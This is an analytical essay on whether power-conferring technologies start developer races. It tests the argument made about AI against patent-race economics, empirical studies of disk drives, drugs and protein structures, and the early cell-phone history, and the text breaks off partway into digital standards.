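# Do new technologies start races among developers? The argument and the record from cell phones, smartphones, game consoles and AI

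## What does the argument claim, and what counts as a race?

People often argue that when a new technology gives its owners power, other developers want it too, and each hurries because the others are hurrying. On this view, developers take less care when they hurry, and one who slows down alone loses ground without stopping the others. People now make this argument mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), but they state it as a rule about technology in general and often support it with older rivalries among the makers of phones, game consoles and video recorders.

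A widely heard version comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about the social effects of technology. Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that people inside AI companies called him and Raskin in January 2023 to warn that the "arms race dynamic" was out of control. The two interviewed about a hundred people, then gave a talk based on the interviews shortly before OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Raskin gives three rules of technology: a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibility; if it confers power, it will start a race; and if people do not coordinate, the race will end in tragedy. The center's *The Three Rules of Humane Tech* (2023) uses nearly the same wording and adds that no one company can solve the problem alone.

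Their example for the rules was social media. Harris had described the contest among platforms as an arms race years earlier, in Stanford eCorner's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017). According to the Center for Humane Technology, when TikTok introduces a more addictive feature, Facebook and Twitter have to copy it to keep up. This plausibly explains why it is hard for a platform to show restraint in design. It is weaker support for the idea that the first company to arrive wins, since TikTok arrived years after the other two and the Center itself calls it the most popular app among American teenagers.

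### The argument in steps

Taken apart, the argument has six steps:

1. The technology confers power on whoever has it.
2. Rivals see this and enter.
3. Each speeds up because the others do.
4. Speed crowds out care.
5. One developer who stops changes nothing and loses.
6. So only coordination helps.

Each step needs evidence of its own, because any of them can fail while the ones before it hold.

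A technology that confers power does not always start a race. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Harris himself says that people know how to make cobalt bombs and blinding laser weapons and have chosen not to. The second rule uses the word "will", so if it is read literally, even one such case disproves it. If it is read as a claim about what usually happens, testing it requires counting how many technologies started races and how many did not. Scott Alexander objects in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody came to rule the world by winning a race for electricity.

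Rivals can also enter a market without hurrying one another. A newcomer sometimes enlarges the market, and a firm whose own sales grow when a rival launches has a weaker reason to rush. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) studied worldwide mobile-app data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found little evidence of a zero-sum contest, and major launches tended to expand the whole category. App use is only one kind of reward, though, and a company may care far more about having the most capable model.

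Writers about AI have spent the most effort on the step of the argument that concerns whether speed crowds out care. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company able to move resources freely between safety and other work will fund safety only until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. At the extreme, rivals cut safety until winning is barely worth it even for the winner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that cutting safety may gain companies nothing. If one company trims its testing and the others follow, all of them end up with less safety than they wanted and in roughly the same relative positions.

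*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence too. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development, and falling behind led them towards Unsafe. If the same is true of companies, whichever company is behind would feel the most pressure to cut corners. But it is far from certain that the result carries over, because an idealised game is very different from a firm with customers, lawyers and regulators.

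Those outside forces can break the link between speed and carelessness. Harris remarks in the talk that we do not put passengers on an untested aeroplane, and aircraft makers still compete hard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers who abandon safety may arrive first, but concedes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, at least inside one country.

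The fifth step combines two claims, that stopping has no effect on the others and that it hurts the one who stops. Either could be true without the other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the second claim, saying that cautious developers who slow down would give unscrupulous ones an advantage. Harris and Raskin gave a reason to doubt the first in their talk. In response to the worry that slower American releases would mean losing to China, they said that Chinese developers were often following American work and learning from openly released models, so slower releases would slow China as well. If the pursuers are fast followers, meaning developers that trail closely and benefit from what the leader has already worked out, then a leader's pause does affect them.

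This matters for unilateral restraint, which means slowing, delaying or withholding a technology without assurance that rivals will do the same. How much a developer loses by holding back depends on payoffs that differ from case to case, and the bare argument does not include them.

The last step can also fail if "coordination" means an agreement among the developers. Raskin mentions in the talk a proposal to make the makers of a model liable for the harm it does. Liability changes each developer's incentives without requiring rivals to agree to anything. People also draw opposite conclusions from the first five steps. Harris and Raskin conclude that developers must coordinate, and they point to nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. Others conclude that they should go faster. Raskin describes their reasoning in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* as the belief that if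 they don't do it, somebody else will, so it is inevitable. He replies that people confuse "very, very hard" with "impossible".

### Races and ordinary competition

Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the word "race". In a *technology race*, the reward depends on being earlier than others, so each developer's pace responds to the others' pace. Two drug companies seeking a patent on the same molecule are in a technology race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* uses a similar definition from the economists Grossman and Shapiro, in which companies compete to develop the same technology and whichever finishes first earns the most. In *ordinary competition*, several firms can earn well at the same time, and a firm that is somewhat later loses little. For example, a second bakery can open on a street six months after the first, and both can make a living.

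An *arms race* is a contest over relative strength. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gave the textbook example in Time in 2023: two enemies both spend money on weapons, neither gains an advantage, and neither can stop without falling behind. Such a race needs no finish line. As the EA Forum's *Technology race* entry notes, people often call any technology race an "arms race", which obscures whether the race has a finish line. If it doesn't, being a few months late may matter little as long as one keeps up. An argument published by the Lowy Institute in January 2026 relies on this point. Its author takes the rivalry between the United States and China over AI seriously, but denies that it has a clear end point or a medal for first place.

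Two further terms concern what the early developer wins. A *first-mover advantage* is a lasting gain from being first to market. Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse* gives the example of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, which came before its large competitors and so became the first choice for companies that ran smartphone applications. A *network effect* occurs when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or make things for it. Video recorders are the usual example. As more households bought VHS machines, studios released more films on VHS tape, which gave other households more reason to buy a machine.

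Video recorders also show that a market can have a single winner without rewarding the first to arrive. Sony's Betamax format came out before JVC's VHS. According to The Innovation Show's *The AI Battle Mirrors Past Format Wars*, VHS overtook Betamax because its tapes ran longer and JVC licensed the format to many manufacturers. The network effect then helped VHS drive Betamax out of the market. The argument about racing depends only on the reward for being early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* doesn't separate that reward from having a single winner when it describes AI as a "winner-take-all" contest in which the first to reach key capabilities captures most of the reward.

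### Racing, and having a reason to race

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that all the developers in an industry can be rushing without being in a race, because what people are doing and what it is in their interest to do are separate questions. She imagines a room of champions playing chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes go to the best checkers player. The event is not a chess tournament even though everyone is playing chess, and the players' strategy is a mistake.

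She compares AI to the Trojan horse. Several cities strain to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get one in first and use what is inside to outclass it. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' efforts are not evidence either way.

Grace thinks the distinction matters in practice because developers use the supposed race to justify placing heavy burdens on other people, and to justify giving up on coordination on the grounds that their rivals will never stop. Both justifications depend on the incentives. If rushing is a mistake for the rivals too, somebody might talk them out of it.

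Readers of the LessWrong copy of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that a rival's horse affects you too. If it holds soldiers, they will also attack you, and if it holds treasure, the rival has beaten you. One reader suggested imagining a single city whose districts each pull in their own horse. This is a good objection to the analogy, because refusing a horse no longer keeps anyone safe, but I don't think it undermines the distinction.

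Even when developers share the same risk of disaster, whether one should speed up depends on how much rushing raises that risk. It can't learn that by watching its rivals speed up.

### Four tests

Evidence that developers rushed a past technology therefore supports only part of the argument. To support the whole argument, a case must include entry, speed-up, corner-cutting (lowering quality, testing or safety to finish sooner) and a penalty for waiting (the sales, lead or influence a developer loses by moving later than its rivals).

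| Test | A case passes if | A case fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Other developers begin competing versions once the first has shown its worth | The pioneer stays alone, or others look at the technology and decline |
| Speed-up | A developer brings a launch forward or raises its spending in answer to a rival | Plans stay as they were, or everyone quickens for a shared reason such as cheaper chips |
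| Corner-cutting | A developer drops planned tests, or ships faults it knew about, to finish sooner | Quality holds, or the faults have some other cause |
| Penalty for waiting | Slower developers lose sales, lead or influence because they were late | Latecomers catch up or overtake, or lose because their product was worse or dearer |

It is easy to check whether new developers entered, but harder to check whether rivals made developers speed up, because that is a claim about causes. Public statements are poor evidence for it. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive Satya Nadella said "A race starts today". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites this remark as a sign of the corporate race, but it shows how Nadella wanted people to see the launch. A dated plan that Microsoft changed after a rival's move would be better evidence.

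Grace's distinction matters most for the penalty for waiting. If developers entered, sped up and cut corners but would have faced no penalty for waiting, they raced without good reason. That would still be bad for customers, but it would undermine the excuse that nobody could slow down without losing out.

Harris and Raskin do not define "power", and the tests cannot resolve this ambiguity. Their examples range from users' attention to military dominance. A console maker that outsells its rivals gains market share and some hold over game publishers, which is a modest kind of power. If the result from consoles is negative, a defender of the argument could fairly reply that the stakes were too low to start a race. But then a positive result should not count in the argument's favour either.

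### Why these cases, and what they cannot show

Smartphones and consoles come up so often because they are recent, their sales figures and launch dates are easy to find, and each had several strong rivals. The Innovation Show's column uses both, along with video recorders, as templates for the contest among AI companies. *The war between competing AI models* (Ma, 2026) reports Deutsche Bank analyst Adrian Cox's view that open and closed AI models will coexist, as Apple's and Google's phone systems do, rather than compete until one is driven out, as VHS and Betamax did. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) compares the AI race to the "browser wars" of the 1990s, when Netscape and Microsoft fought over the software people used to reach the web.

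All of these writers chose cases that people already remembered as wars, so the cases are useless for estimating how often new technologies start races. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 technologies conferred power and 10 of them set off races. Eight of those 10 became famous rivalries, and so did 2 of the other 90. Races would then have occurred in 80 percent of the famous cases, but in only 10 percent of all the cases. To estimate the true rate, a researcher would have to list the technologies before knowing how each turned out.

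There is a similar bias within each case. The Innovation Show's column mentions the losers only in brackets: Sega's Saturn and Dreamcast and the Atari Jaguar among consoles, and BlackBerry, Symbian and Palm among phones. But one can test the claim that waiting puts developers at a disadvantage only by asking whether the losers failed because they were late or for some other reason.

Famous rivalries can still be useful evidence because they are biased in a known direction, in favour of the argument. If one passes all four tests, we learn that the chain can happen, but not how often it does. A failure on any test counts for more, because these are the cases in which a race should have been easiest to find.

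## When do rival developers speed up, according to economic theory and industry data?

Economists usually study technology races through the patent race, a simple case in which the first firm to finish an invention gets a legal monopoly on it and the others get nothing. In the standard models, rivalry sometimes makes developers slow down, even though speed is rewarded more heavily than in most real markets.

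### The patent-race model

Suppose a firm spends x on research and succeeds at a rate h(x). At a rate of 2 a year, it would succeed after six months on average. Its rivals have a combined success rate of a. The winner receives a prize worth V, and the interest rate r makes money less valuable the later it comes. Breakthroughs arrive at random, and past work does not make one more likely today.

What rivalry does to the firm depends on when it pays for its research. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assumed that it pays x every year until somebody wins. While the race lasts, the firm gains h(x)V a year on average and pays x. The race ends at the combined rate h(x) + a, so after discounting it lasts the equivalent of 1/(h(x) + a + r) years. Multiplying the yearly gain by that length gives the firm's expected value, leaving out any fixed cost of entry:

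(h(x)V − x) / (h(x) + a + r)

A year earlier Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had assumed that the firm pays x once, at the start. Its expected value is then:

h(x)V / (h(x) + a + r) − x

Suppose h(x) = √x, so a firm must spend four times as much to double its success rate. Let V = 10 and r = 0.1. The table shows the success rate that earns the firm the most.

| Rivals' success rate (a) | Firm's best rate if it pays until someone wins | Firm's best rate if it pays in advance |
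| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no rivals) | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 3.27 | 0.95 |

When the rivals' rate rises from 1 to 3, a firm that pays as it goes speeds up by more than a third, while a firm that pays in advance slows down by about 15 percent.

A firm that pays as it goes spends less on working fast when its rivals are strong, because the race will end sooner and it will pay its high running costs for a shorter time. A firm that pays in advance spends the same amount however long the race lasts, so strong rivals only lower its chance of getting the money back. Most real projects involve both kinds of cost. A firm can stop paying researchers once it has lost the race, but it can't get back the cost of a factory.

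Even a firm that pays in advance works faster with some rivals than with none. In Loury's model, more rivalry raises a firm's spending while the firm's own success rate exceeds a + r, and lowers it once the rate falls below a + r. In the example, spending peaks when a is almost exactly 1.

An invention can arrive sooner when more firms are trying, even if each one works more slowly. If two identical firms pay in advance, each works at a rate of about 1.12, and the first success comes after about five months on average. With four firms, each works at a rate of 0.96, but the first success comes after about three months. The earlier arrival of a technology in a crowded field therefore doesn't show that any single developer sped up.

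Loury also found that, for a given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society, and this remains true in Lee and Wilde's version of the model. Each firm counts the whole prize as a gain, even when it has only taken the prize from a rival that would have finished soon afterwards. In the example with two identical firms that pay as they go, each chooses a rate of about 3.37 and can expect to earn 3.27. If both could hold to a rate of 0.66, each could expect to earn about 4.34.

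In the same two-firm example, restraint by one developer delays the invention, contrary to the claim that it changes nothing. Suppose one firm cuts its rate to 0.66 on its own and the other sees this and adjusts. The other firm's best reply is to slow from 3.37 to about 2.10, since it is now less likely to lose. The invention then takes about 4.4 months to arrive on average, up from 1.8, but the expected earnings of the firm that held back fall from 3.27 to about 2.15. If the firms paid in advance, the rival would hardly react. If one firm halved its rate from 1.12, the other would slow only to about 1.08.

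### Giving up, and having something to lose

No firm can pull ahead in these models, because one that has worked for years is no closer to success than one that has just started. Real projects usually build on earlier work, and when they do, it matters which firm is ahead.

Suppose an invention takes ten steps, each step takes the same known time, and firms can see each other's progress. A firm one step behind will lose unless the leader stops, so it quits to save its money. The leader then has no rival and no reason to hurry. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) review such models in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* They note that even a tiny head start makes all of the leader's identical rivals drop out at once, which they say nobody has observed in the real world.

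Thompson and Kuhn credit Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) with showing that when an invention takes several stages and chance affects each one, a firm that is behind can catch up, and will try if the prize is large enough. Suppose two firms are equally likely to make each breakthrough, and the leader needs one more while the follower needs two. The follower must make the next two, so it wins a quarter of the time. If it needs three, it wins an eighth of the time. If it falls far enough behind, its expected winnings no longer cover its costs and it gives up.

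Followers can also overtake the leader, or leapfrog, because they are more efficient, want the prize more, or have knowledge from earlier projects that makes new research cheaper. In all these models, though, rivals race hardest when they are close together. An industry may be quiet because nobody wants the prize much, or because the leader has already discouraged everyone else.

Leaders have their own reason to go slowly, since a firm that already sells a product gains less from a new one that replaces it. *Disruptive Timing*, a recent theoretical paper on how new firms displace established ones, cites Reinganum (1983) as one source of this idea. Suppose the firm in the example that pays as it goes also has an old product, which earns 0.5 a year until somebody makes the invention and nothing afterwards. With no rivals, the firm's best success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.61. With rivals who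 succeed at a rate of 1, it falls only from 2.39 to 2.32, because the rivals will probably soon make the old product worthless anyway.

So an established firm may be slow when it feels safe and nearly as fast as a newcomer when it doesn't. It may even have more reason to invest than the newcomer. *Disruptive Timing* cites Gilbert and Newbery (1982) on how innovating can protect a firm's position. A monopolist usually loses more from sharing its market than the newcomer gains, so it will pay to keep the newcomer out.

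The gap between rival firms is one explanation for the "inverted U", in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition gets tougher (Aghion and others, 2005). When two firms are level, tougher competition reduces what each earns if it doesn't innovate, so each tries harder to get ahead. When one firm is well behind, tougher competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it tries less. If competition is mild, most industries consist of firms that are roughly level, so making it tougher speeds up innovation. If competition is already fierce, more industries have a leader and a follower that is far behind, so making it tougher slows innovation.

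Grebel and Nesta (2017), in *Technological Spillovers, Product Market Rivalry and R&D Investment*, modelled two rival firms and found that research by one can lead the other to do more or less, depending on how directly their products compete and how much knowledge leaks between them. Theory therefore allows almost any answer to the speed-up test, and only data can show which answer is common.

### Disk drives and drugs

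Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, examined which firms in the computer disk drive industry innovated. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more than the leader did, as Reinganum's work would suggest. Lerner allowed for differences in technological opportunity, firms' difficulty in raising money, and firms entering and leaving the industry.

Lerner also found that followers' tendency to innovate more than leaders was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use, and when there were many entrants. Racing would explain the first result, because a firm that builds drives for its own computers has less reason to care who sells the best drive. Followers might also innovate more simply because it is easier to copy a leader than to be one, but it is harder to see why copying alone would produce this difference between firms. This is fairly good evidence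 that firms' efforts depended on where they stood against their rivals.

Followers that tried harder did not always overtake the leaders. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a racing model with several product generations on data from the rigid disk drive industry from 1977 to 1997. Small firms sold their own innovations when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one. In mature generations, they licensed their innovations to others, and the leaders stayed ahead. Followers therefore had their best chance when the technology was about to change.

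The evidence from drug discovery suggests that firms there don't race, even though the importance of patents would seem to make a race even more likely. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal records from ten major pharmaceutical firms, broken down by research programme, to test whether each firm raised its spending because the others had raised theirs.

Rival drug companies may invest at the same time because of a shared cause. For example, ten companies may all start programmes on a disease in the year that university scientists discover how it works. Once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for such causes, the firms' investments were only weakly correlated.

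Cockburn and Henderson also found that a firm's own research was more productive when its rivals' research went well. In a winner-take-all race it should be less productive, because every discovery by a rival leaves one fewer to make. The firms seem to have learned a good deal from each other's results. Cockburn and Henderson concluded that the more extreme models, in which rivals use up the value of the prize in trying to win it, probably describe drug research badly. They didn't rule out strategic behaviour, since some models of it also predict weak correlations.

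In these studies, rival developers sped up in disk drives but mostly did not in drugs. One plausible reason is that a drug firm gained more from knowing about a rival's success than from being ahead of that rival. But the studies also measured different things. Lerner looked at who innovated, while Cockburn and Henderson looked at who spent money.

### Speed and quality in structural biology

The best evidence on corner-cutting comes from science. Darwin complained that naming a species after its first describer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether competition leads to careless work, using the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Biologists compete to publish a structure first because most of the credit goes to the first team. The data bank also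 holds objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

In one economic model, a scientist can let a project mature, which improves it, or publish sooner, which reduces the risk that somebody else publishes first. Promising projects attract more teams, which raises that risk. If the model is right, scientists hurry most, and do their poorest work, on the most important questions.

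To measure how promising a project was, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts that a researcher could have known beforehand. They then compared structures near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) with structures near the bottom (the 10th), among about 16,000 from university and industry laboratories:

- Teams working on a promising structure were over 60 percent more likely to be in a race with another team. The chance rose from about 6 percent to nearly 10 percent.
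- They took about two and a half months less between collecting their data and depositing the structure, which typically took about 1.8 years for the less promising ones.
- Quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between an average structure and one at the edge of the bottom quarter.

To check whether important molecules are just harder to study, Hill and Stein allowed for the molecules' size and complexity, which shrank the estimated effect on quality by only about a tenth. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public funding to map many proteins and seldom compete to publish. In those groups, quality fell less as projects became more promising, and the more promising projects took slightly longer. Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers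 who thought they had more competition planned to work faster and make fewer quality checks.

This comes close to showing that rivalry itself causes researchers to cut corners, but the evidence that it speeds them up is weaker. When Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same lab head, the difference in quality remained large, at about half a standard deviation, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

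The structural genomics groups, who were hardly racing, deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average than university scientists did. This may be partly because their molecules were smaller and simpler. But university scientists also usually held a structure back until they had a paper ready to submit, while structural genomics groups often wrote no paper. Competition for credit thus seems to have made university scientists faster on popular molecules than on unpopular ones, while leaving them slower than groups that hardly competed and delaying other people's use of their structures.

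When scientists rushed, others bore most of the cost. Other teams later repeated much of the work and recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure nearly always requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the data bank opened in 1971.

Losing one of these races carried only a moderate penalty, but that was enough to affect how carefully people worked. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that winners got more attention than losers but that the contests were far from winner-take-all. Teams whose rivals published first were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their own work.

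### How common patent races are

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Graham Gray both filed for patents on the telephone on 14 February 1876. Thompson and Kuhn wanted to know how often such races happen. Races are usually hard to see in patent records because the loser doesn't get a patent on the invention.

To solve this problem, they used the letters that American patent examiners write to applicants. When an examiner thinks an earlier application already covers an invention, the examiner rejects the overlapping claims and names the earlier application. The patent office generally keeps applications secret for 18 months, so if two firms file within that time, neither could have read the other's application before filing. Thompson and Kuhn called two such applications "patent twins" if an examiner rejected part of the later one because of the earlier one. For example, Cardiac Pacemakers applied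 in April 2005 for a patent that covered, among other things, ways of detecting events in the heart. Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. Both companies got patents, but Pacesetter's was narrower than it had wanted.

By this measure, 10 to 11 percent of patents were in a race. The share was about 16 percent in computing, 13 percent in communications and 5 percent in biotechnology. The low figure for biotechnology fits with the weak signs of racing that Cockburn and Henderson found in drugs. Thompson and Kuhn offer several explanations for the low figure but don't choose among them. One is that strong patents might discourage firms from entering a race they expect to lose.

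Their method misses races in which one firm quits early and never files. It can also count two firms as racing because they filed at about the same time, even if neither hurried or even knew about the other. Thompson and Kuhn accept that some of their racers were probably unaware of the race. The 10 percent figure is therefore good evidence on entry, since it shows how often rivals work on the same invention at once, but it is weak evidence on whether they speed each other up.

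Thompson and Kuhn's study is more useful on the penalty for losing. When two firms file within six months of each other, accidents such as a patent lawyer's illness may well decide who is first, so Thompson and Kuhn could treat winning as nearly random and compare what winners and losers did next. Winners were 11 percent more likely to do further research on the same subject, and did 14 percent more of it. Losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention, as MIT Sloan (2020) reported when the final version of the study came out. But about two thirds of losers still got a patent, though a narrower one. In slides for a 2019 conference, Thompson and Kuhn described the outcome as "winner takes more" rather than the "winner takes all" of theory.

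Thompson and Kuhn found no difference in company-wide profits or research spending between firms that won races and firms that lost them. The largest firms are in so many races that they win about as many as they lose. A firm with many projects can lose one race and do well in others, so the argument that a developer must not fall behind applies more strongly to a young company with a single product.

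By contrast, Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, argues that losing a patent race drives a firm to innovate more than winning does. Hong attributes this to managers' worry about how a loss will look, especially when shareholders want quick results. Both accounts may be right. A losing firm could drop the contested project, as Thompson and Kuhn found, and put more effort into its other research, which can start another race.

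### Does being first to market pay?

The reward for launching a product first is less certain than the reward for winning a patent race. *Disruptive Timing* reviews the main reasons an early firm might keep an advantage. It can claim something that only one firm can have, such as a key supplier or an exclusive partner. Its first customers may find it inconvenient to switch. It also has more time to build things that money can't buy quickly, such as experience.

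Entering a market early also has disadvantages. Customers may not be ready, and the suppliers and makers of companion products may not exist yet. The paper cites Suarez and Lanzolla, among others, on this point. For example, a game console might go on sale before studios have finished any games for it. Firms that enter late, however, must compete with many firms that have years of experience.

In the paper's own model, an established firm sells an old technology, and a newcomer decides when to enter with a new one. The newcomer pays a fixed cost to enter, and the established firm pays its own fixed cost if it switches to the new technology. Both technologies improve on their own over time, and each firm also gets better at whichever one it uses.

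The newcomer sometimes does best by entering immediately, because it can then learn so much that the established firm never finds it worth switching to the new technology. In other conditions the newcomer does better to wait, partly because the established firm keeps getting better at the old technology and would have to give up more experience to switch. The established firm may also choose to lose customers for a while. It lets the newcomer sell an immature product, switches once the technology has improved, and then shares the market.

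Sales soon after a launch are a poor measure of the penalty for waiting, because that penalty may be temporary. In the last example, someone who looked only at the early period would have wrongly concluded that the slower firm had lost.

Sood and Tellis, who study how new technologies replace old ones, describe a pioneer whose lead did not last. Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung displaced the established firms and became the market leader. One example does not establish a general rule, but such cases are easy to miss. Studies that begin with companies still in business leave out the pioneers that failed, so they make being first look better than it is.

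The model in *Disruptive Timing* suggests that an early start gives a firm a lasting advantage when what it learns by selling a product is hard for others to get. The advantage is smaller when the technology improves mainly for reasons outside any one firm, such as cheaper components, because a latecomer can start with a better version and has missed much less learning.

### The conditions for a race

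Theory and data agree most on how the gap between rivals affects their pace. Firms speed up in response to each other when they are close enough for extra effort to change who finishes first. The disk drive makers Lerner studied worked harder when they were behind, but the models imply that a firm with almost no chance of catching up will save its money instead. A leader's slow pace therefore doesn't prove that nobody was racing earlier.

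Developers also speed up only if finishing first is worth more than finishing second, though second place can still be worth something. Biologists who lost races still published, and most inventors who lost still got patents. Whether people hurry seems to depend on how the advantage of being first compares with what they themselves lose by hurrying. A biologist who skipped a check had a better chance of being first, and another laboratory paid to repeat the experiment years later. The same pressure would probably have affected quality less if the first team had had to pay for the repeat itself.

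Rivals are less likely to race if they can use each other's results. When one drug company made progress, its competitors became more productive too, so they lost less by being second. Patents and secrecy limit this learning, which strengthens the reason to be first.

In theory, rivalry should speed up development most when a firm can raise its spending quickly and stop if it loses. If the firm has to commit most of the money years ahead, having many rivals may lead it to spend less or stay out. None of these studies directly tested whether the timing of spending matters.

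Secrecy also keeps people racing when they might otherwise stop. The biologists Hill and Stein studied could not see how far other teams had got, so no team could persuade the others to give up by pulling ahead. An inventor can likewise work for months without knowing that a rival has already filed the winning patent application. In the survey experiment, believing that others were competing was enough to make researchers plan fewer checks, and such a belief can be wrong.

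## Did the cell phone set off a race?

Motorola hurried to build a cell phone in 1973 because it wanted to influence the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that decides who may use which radio frequencies. The story is usually told as a race that Motorola won against AT&T. According to WNYC's *The First Cell Phone Call*, Martin Cooper of Motorola called Joel Engel, his rival at AT&T, that April to tell him that Motorola "had won the race". But nobody could sell cellular service in the United States for another ten years, because the FCC had not released any frequencies for it.

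### Why no company could launch on its own

AT&T began offering telephones in cars in the 1940s. According to IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, it had networks in almost 100 American cities and highway corridors by 1948, and each customer's vehicle carried 80 pounds of equipment. One powerful transmitter served a whole city, so nobody else in the city could use a caller's radio channel until the call ended. Engel recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that Manhattan had only three channels in one frequency band, so a fourth caller could not get through. The systems in nearby towns needed the band's other channels.

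American Heritage's *Cell Phone Revolution* recounts that Donald Ring of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, outlined a solution in a company memo in December 1947. The company would divide a city into small zones, or cells, each with its own transmitter. A weak signal fades within a few miles, so a cell farther away can use the same channel for a different call. When a driver crosses into the next cell, the network moves the call to a free channel there, which engineers call hand-off.

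Bell Labs later settled on a repeating pattern of seven cells. Suppose a company has 700 channels. It splits them into seven sets of 100 and gives each cell in a group of seven a different set, so that no two neighbours share a channel. Then it repeats the pattern across the city. With 70 cells, it can carry 7,000 calls at once, while a single transmitter could carry only 700. If demand grows, the company can halve the radius of each cell. Covering the city then takes about four times as many cells, which can carry about 28,000 calls.

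The design therefore needed a block of several hundred channels, which only the FCC could grant. According to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, Bell asked for frequencies in 1947, and the FCC refused. The FCC then set aside a large band for new television channels, which broadcasters hardly used. Bell asked again in 1958, and the FCC did nothing. In 1968 the FCC finally opened a proceeding, Docket 18262, on giving part of the television band to mobile radio, and in 1971 AT&T filed a detailed design.

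The fight over the docket lasted another ten years. Broadcasters wanted to keep the frequencies, and vehicle fleet operators wanted them for ordinary two-way radio. Small radio-telephone companies feared that Bell would dominate the new service. Future cell phone buyers had no lobby, since most had never heard of the idea.

### Motorola's prototype

Motorola made two-way radios for police forces and businesses and supplied much of the equipment for AT&T's car phones. AT&T now wanted the sole right to run cellular networks. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Martin Cooper* (2008), Cooper says the worst thing Motorola could imagine was for AT&T "to take over our business". He also disliked AT&T's focus on car phones. He told KPBS (2012) that under an AT&T monopoly you would be "trapped in your car" instead of in your home or office.

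According to Invention & Technology's *Hold The Phone*, Cooper learned in late October 1972 that AT&T had a long-range project on portable phones. The FCC had scheduled hearings for May 1973. Cooper's boss, John Mitchell, told his managers they had to do something spectacular, and Cooper proposed a phone that people could hold in one hand. On 4 December he gave Motorola's chief industrial designer six weeks to design it. By March the engineers had a working phone, and on 3 April Motorola showed it to reporters in New York. Cooper recalls that hundreds of people worked on the phone and its base stations, and that other engineering work at Motorola stopped. Motorola could move this fast partly because it had already spent years shrinking the parts of its car phones.

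The result was a prototype. It weighed about two and a half pounds, contained more than a thousand parts and ran for about 20 minutes on a charge, and an engineer had to stand by at every demonstration in case it failed. Motorola then took it to Washington and drove members of Congress and FCC commissioners around the city in vans, along carefully chosen routes. *Invention & Technology* calls the New York demonstration "basically a stunt" and says Motorola really wanted more frequencies for car phones, which it expected to be a lucrative market. Cooper, in the Marconi Society's *Cutting the Cord*, describes the phone as a way to convince the FCC not to extend Bell's monopoly.

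The memo and the six-week order show that Motorola sped up because of a rival. But its deadline was a hearing, and beating AT&T by a month would have earned it nothing from customers, because no customer could yet use either company's phone.

It is doubtful that the stunt swayed the FCC. CBS News reports that it impressed the agency so much that it opened the industry to competition, and Cooper agrees. Engel told Invention & Technology that it had no effect. The later decisions give Engel's view some support. In a comment on Hausman (1997), *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, the FCC economist Gregory Rosston pointed out that FCC decisions in 1974 and 1975, after the demonstrations, would still have given the cellular frequencies to a single operator. The FCC did not settle on two operators in each area until 1981, and even then it said that it did not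 expect cheap handheld phones to be widely available for some time.

### The first networks

Other countries opened networks while the Americans argued. Japan's first network began service in Tokyo in 1979, and the Nordic countries followed in 1981. According to Engel, AT&T had helped these countries by filing its design with the FCC, which made the design public.

In the United States the FCC allowed only trials. AT&T began one in Chicago in 1979, with car phones. Motorola arranged another in Washington around 1981, using a lighter version of its handheld phone. Cooper says that the local operator, who later became very rich from cellular service, doubted it would ever amount to much, so Motorola had to lend him money and pressure him to take part.

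Illinois Bell began commercial service in Chicago in late 1983. Motorola's handheld phone cost about $4,000 and often failed to get a signal indoors. Nearly all the early customers bought car phones.

### The contest over digital standards

These first networks carried voices as analogue signals. By the late 1980s better chips had made it practical to turn speech into digital data, which let operators fit about three times as many calls into the same frequencies. The extra capacity was valuable because a cell site could cost as much as a million dollars. A phone and a network have to use the same method, so companies formed coalitions around rival standards.

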